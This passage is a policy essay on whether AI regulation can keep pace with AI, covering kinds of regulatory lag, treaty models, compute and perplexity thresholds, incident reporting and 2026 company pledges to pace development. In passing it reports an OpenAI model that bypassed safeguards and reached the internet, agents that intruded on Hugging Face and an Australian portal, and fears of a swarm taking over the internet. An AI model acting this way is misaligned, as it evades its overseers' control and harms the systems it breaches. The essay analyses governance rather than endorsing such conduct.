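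The Harvard scholar Sheila Jasanoff, in *Law, Science, and Technology*, argues that the law also shapes technology from the start, for example through patents and liability for accidents. In AI, American export rules affect how quickly Chinese companies can train models, and copyright law affects what material developers can use. The governments that supposedly can't keep up with AI therefore partly determine how fast it develops.

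Jasanoff and two colleagues also show in *CRISPR Democracy* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2015) that early action does not guarantee good rules. At the Asilomar conference of 1975, biologists agreed on safety measures for moving genes between organisms before any disaster had occurred. But they concentrated on accidental escapes from laboratories, left ethics and biosecurity off the agenda, and did not consider the deliberate release of modified organisms. Genetically modified crops later caused years of bitter conflict over the questions the conference had left out. The AI companies that signed the Seoul commitments also acted early, and they too kept the most important decision, the threshold for intolerable risk, for themselves.

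An older case also supports the critics. In his foreword to the book by Marchant and colleagues, Peter French introduces the pacing problem with the Luddites, English textile workers who began smashing machines in November 1811 because the machines threatened their livelihoods. Parliament responded quickly to protect the factory owners. By March 1812 it had made machine-breaking punishable by death, but it did very little for the workers.

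The critics are right that a late law may reflect someone's preference, but Jasanoff doesn't deny that deliberation can be too slow. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Book Review* (2016), her book *The Ethics of Invention* argues that ethical debate has lagged behind innovation. Delay is also a problem for governments that sincerely want to act, because a treaty takes months or years to negotiate and AI will keep changing in the meantime.

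### Four kinds of lag

"Institutions are too slow" can mean that governments don't know enough, take too long to write rules, don't enforce the rules they have, or don't want to act.

#### Lag in knowledge

The evidence for a lag in knowledge is strong, for developers as well as governments. OpenAI was slow to trace the Hugging Face intrusion to its own agents, and the UN panel found that most governments lack the expertise to assess frontier models. Some of this ignorance is only a failure to pass on information, as in the Australian case.

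The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. Acting early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. The report adds that tests before release don't reliably predict how a model will behave in real use, so more testing alone won't remove the dilemma.

A simple calculation shows when it makes sense to act despite thin evidence. Suppose that a year of waiting would reveal whether a danger is real, that an unnecessary rule would do 1 unit of harm, and that going without a necessary one would do 20. If the danger has probability *p*, the expected harm is 1 − *p* from acting now and 20*p* from waiting, so the government should act now if *p* is more than 1/21, or about 5%. If a mistaken rule were hard to repeal and did 10 units of harm, the threshold would rise to 33%. Thin evidence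 is therefore not always a reason to wait. The case for waiting is stronger when a bad rule would last a long time, as the ban on food additives did, and weaker when the harm from the danger would be catastrophic.

#### Lag in rule-making

Voluntary international rules often take far less time than binding ones. The G7 launched its Hiroshima process in May 2023 and published its code for developers five months later. The AI Act, which is binding, took 39 months. Governments can agree quickly on texts that require little of them, so speed is a poor measure of success. Some of the extra time for binding law is also useful, because it allows public debate or, in the case of the AI Act, gave legislators time to respond to ChatGPT.

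#### Lag in enforcement

Developers of general-purpose models had duties under the AI Act for a year before the Commission could fine them for breaches. The Act's duties for high-risk systems have been delayed longer. As of October 2026, the Council of Europe's AI convention still had too few ratifications to enter into force. These texts were all finished, so faster drafting would not have helped. Enforcement needs technical standards, trained staff and, for a treaty, ratification.

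#### Lag in political will

A lack of political will is the obstacle if a quicker procedure would not have produced a rule either. That is probably the case for autonomous weapons, because the states that now block the talks would probably stay outside a treaty that the others adopted by majority vote.

Governments were much quicker in 2026 when they saw an interest in acting. The United States issued its order on Claude Fable 5 within a week of the model's release, and Washington and Beijing announced their incident channel ten weeks after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. These measures were easier than a treaty with inspections, and acting quickly had a drawback, since Washington soon had to relax its order. But both measures make it hard to argue that governments are simply unable to respond to AI in time.

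Political will can also change suddenly. The United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom had discussed a ban on nuclear tests for years without agreeing on inspections. In July 1963, nine months after the Cuban missile crisis, they settled on a partial ban in less than two weeks. They managed it by leaving out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify.

A serious AI accident might change governments' minds in the same way, but they may not find such an easy compromise. A pause would need an inspection system that does not yet exist. In Gan's model, the time to respond to cheating would keep shrinking as long as both sides kept adding chips.

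## How could rules keep pace with AI?

Governments can try to change their rules faster or get AI developers to slow down. Treaties on the ozone layer, aviation and infectious disease already allow binding rules to change without new ratification, and a treaty on AI could use the same methods. Slowing AI has so far depended on promises by the companies that build it. In 2026 those companies delayed training for weeks at a time, and each decided for itself when to start again.

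### Treaties that can change without a new treaty

A framework treaty sets a goal and creates regular meetings, but leaves firm obligations to later agreements called protocols. Governments used this method to protect the ozone layer. The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed them to little beyond research and sharing information, but it gave them a forum, and two years later they agreed on binding cuts in the Montreal Protocol. But the method can stall. Governments signed a framework treaty on climate change in 1992, and more than thirty years of meetings have produced much weaker limits.

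Each new protocol needs ratification, the step that has held up the Council of Europe's AI convention. The Montreal Protocol partly avoids this through "adjustments". Once a chemical is on the treaty's list, the parties can tighten its limits by consensus or, if that fails, by a two-thirds majority that includes most of the developing countries voting and most of the developed ones. The new limit binds every party six months after formal notice, even those that voted against it. In 1987 the parties agreed to halve their use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals by 1999. In 1990 they decided to stop using them by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the deadline for developed countries forward to 1996.

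Adding a new group of chemicals still takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. The parties agreed to add hydrofluorocarbons, a group of refrigerants, in 2016, but the United States did not ratify the change until 2022.

An AI treaty could divide decisions in the same way. States would ratify a list of dangers, such as help with making biological weapons, and could then change the tests and limits for each danger by majority vote. But every state would give up its veto over those changes. A government that expects AI to decide the balance of military power is unlikely to let other countries vote on how capable its models may be.

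Aviation leaves more of the work to experts. A commission of specialists at the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, drafts technical standards, and a council of 36 states adopts them by a two-thirds vote as annexes to a 1944 treaty. A standard takes effect unless most member states object, and a country that can't comply must tell the others how its practice differs. This process still usually takes about two years. At the recent pace, the length of tasks AI can complete would grow 64-fold in that time. Similar annexes for AI would therefore work better for rules that go out of date slowly, such as how to audit a laboratory, than for a list of dangerous capabilities.

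### How a computing threshold ages

The AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ training operations becomes outdated as algorithms improve. If the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, then two years later a model can match one trained with 10²⁵ operations using 10²⁵/3², or about 1.1 × 10²⁴, and fall below the threshold.

Lowering the threshold on a fixed timetable wouldn't solve the problem, because nobody knows the right rate. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, estimated that the computation needed for a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months, with an uncertainty range of about five to 14 months.

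| Time for the computation needed to halve | Operations needed after two years | After four years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 3.6 × 10²³ | 1.3 × 10²² |
| 8 months | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.6 × 10²³ |
| 14 months | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 9.3 × 10²³ |

After four years, the highest figure is about 70 times the lowest. A threshold might cover many harmless models if it is based on the lowest figure, or miss dangerous ones if it is based on the highest.

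The threshold also covers more models as developers spend more on training. GPT-4 was probably the first model above 10²⁵ operations when OpenAI released it in March 2023, and by June 2025 Epoch AI had counted more than 30. The rule can therefore cover models that are no longer at the frontier. The European Commission can correct this fairly quickly because it has the power to amend the threshold. The European Parliament and the member states normally have three months to object.

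### Limits tied to what a model can do

A capability trigger avoids some of these problems. If tests show that a model can do something dangerous, such as help a novice make a biological weapon, its developer must have certain safeguards in place before going further. The rule applies no matter how little computation went into training the model. Anthropic adopted a policy of this kind in 2023, and the companies that made the Seoul commitments promised similar ones.

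The trigger depends on a good measurement, though, and developers often discover a capability only after they have built the model. On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity as a common yardstick. It measures how well a model predicts the next token in a text it has not seen, and lower scores are better. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives the logarithm of the score as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, and 0.91 for GPT-4. If Pachocki uses natural logarithms, as researchers usually do, a logarithm of 0.99 means that the model gave the correct token a geometric average probability of about 37%. At 0.69, the probability would be 50%.

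Pachocki says that powerful abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics appeared at scores below 0.8, and he expects more between 0.68 and 0.7, though he doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on a score they won't pass until they can monitor AI better. They now rely heavily on reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers, and he expects such methods to become less reliable.

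The scores are hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. If two models predict the same passage with a total error of 100, but one divides it into 130 tokens and the other into 170, their scores per token are 0.77 and 0.59. Dividing the error by the number of letters would remove this difference, but the companies would also need to test on the same text and keep it out of their training data.

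A limit on perplexity would also miss gains made after the first stage of training, because further training can make a model much more useful without improving its predictions of ordinary text. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Google DeepMind researchers say a low score doesn't prove accuracy. Still, a METR employee quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thinks perplexity is a much better basis for pacing than computing power alone, because efficiency gains seem to explain much of the recent acceleration.

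The proposal doesn't set a first limit, specify the safety milestone or identify who would verify it, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). Until developers settle those questions, outsiders can use the metric to follow progress, but it doesn't restrain anyone.

### A duty to report within a day

Reporting duties go out of date more slowly than limits, because they can apply to whatever goes wrong. The International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every country, show how such a duty could work. When a government learns of an unusual outbreak, it assesses the event against four criteria: it has a serious effect on public health, it is unexpected, it could spread abroad, and it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If the event meets any two, the government must notify the World Health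 Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of completing the assessment. Each country keeps an office that can be reached at all times.

A similar test for AI would probably have covered the agent that entered Australia's health-statistics portal, because the event was unexpected and had already crossed a border. If OpenAI had promptly told the US government, Australia would then have heard within a day of the US assessment, instead of after 84 days.

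The health rules partly address late reports by letting the WHO use news reports and other unofficial sources. It can then ask the government concerned to confirm them, and that government must give a first reply within 24 hours. On 1 January 2020, after finding public reports of pneumonia cases in Wuhan, the WHO asked China about them. China replied on 3 January, after the deadline, but the WHO had no power to punish it. An AI agency could likewise start from the victim's report, which would have helped in the Hugging Face case.

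Countries may also suffer for reporting a danger. South Africa promptly reported the Omicron variant of the coronavirus in November 2021, and other governments banned flights from southern Africa within days. An AI company that reports an accident might lose customers or reveal a security flaw. Governments could encourage companies to report accidents by keeping early reports confidential and punishing concealment more severely than the accident.

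### The call to pace the frontier

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes the tools as preparation in case slowing down ever becomes necessary. The letter did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

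Anthropic's Dario Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), arguing that companies must improve their models more slowly because AI was beginning to speed up the development of its own successors. His other reason was that a more capable version of the agent swarm that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over much of the internet within six to 12 months. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour, but that researchers could now use an extra year or two well because current models show how such behaviour arises.

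His plan has three steps:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each company gives outside experts the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
- **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

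Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, whom Amodei compares to the supervisors that banking regulators sometimes place inside banks. He says some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and need government support, probably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with the call to slow down and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk of the AI developer xAI endorsed the essay but expected companies to continue research and withhold new capabilities from public release, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed to Meta's own decision to delay a model over safety concerns, ETV Bharat reported. President Trump rejected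 a slowdown. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times called Amodei's plan an attempt to "curb China's AI development", as quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force, according to NDTV Profit. It might make companies easier to compare, much as the G7's reporting scheme does, but it doesn't commit them to slowing down.

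### Promises under competition

Anthropic's record is the best evidence against relying on such promises. In 2023 it pledged to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Semafor reported that Anthropic removed this unconditional pledge in February 2026, and that under the new version it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over competitors. This condition makes sense for Anthropic in a prisoner's dilemma with other companies, but if every company adopted it, none would have to pause in a close race.

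Companies have nonetheless stopped some work to their own disadvantage. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. In September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after one of them bypassed safeguards and reached the internet, and it shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports that OpenAI paused in September without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards. These pauses followed accidents and depended on OpenAI's own judgement.

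No specific incident prompted Anthropic's latest delay. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had postponed the first stage of training for its next model from November until at least January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports his estimate that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week delay would use up about 12% to 23% of such a lead. Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9% that day, so investors did not seem alarmed, although shares move for many reasons.

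The delay is small compared with the recent acceleration. METR, which Anthropic had allowed to study its internal data, estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that speed, a year with a six-week halt to all work would still bring about 1.8 times as much progress as a full year at the old pace. In practice, other work continued. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 earlier in November, according to the Bulgarian news site Actualno.

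Anthropic will also experiment with waiting 14 days before it uses a new frontier model for research to make later models more capable (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Amodei suggests that legislation could set the wait at 60 to 90 days (Common Dreams, 2026, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*). Suppose a company produces a new model every six months and needs each one to start on the next. A 14-day wait would make each cycle about 8% longer, and a 90-day wait about 50% longer. The real effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with older models while they waited.

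Evaluators could make such promises easier to check, and METR's estimate shows that they can learn things the public wouldn't otherwise know. But Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that companies haven't given evaluators full employee-like access, partly to protect trade secrets. A company that can choose what its evaluators see, or ask them to leave, keeps much control over the result.

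### Who would gain from a slower pace?

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects that Amodei called for a slower race when his company was winning it and preparing to sell shares. Leading companies could write standards that suit their own methods, or that smaller competitors can't afford to meet. That risk is a good reason not to let them write the rules alone, but it doesn't show that slowing down is a bad idea, since a limit on the most capable models would restrict the leaders first.

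Amodei agrees that self-regulation is not enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and limits on progress at the frontier. He would let American states pass stricter rules in most areas and keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness. The government would need staff who can enforce such a law. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that evaluates advanced models.

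Other critics think pacing is too weak. Democratic congressman Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently. OpenAI now also favours a limit on how far superintelligence may surpass people, but says in *People must remain in control of the future* that continuing to build smarter AI is imperative. Amodei considers a full halt infeasible and undesirable.

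Slower progress would also postpone benefits. Amodei hopes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Suppose a one-year delay would lose one year of AI's benefits and a catastrophe would lose the equivalent of 100 years. The delay is then worthwhile if it reduces the risk of catastrophe by more than one percentage point. Researchers can't measure risk that precisely, so the case for delay depends largely on whether companies would use the time for safety work they would otherwise skip.

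The hardest objection to a slowdown is that some developers would not join it. Amodei would protect the American lead by restricting exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and by making models harder to steal. That might give American companies room for delays of weeks or months. A US law could also stop them from taking advantage of one another's delays, but it would not bind Chinese developers. A slowdown that lasted longer than the American lead would therefore need a verified agreement with China.
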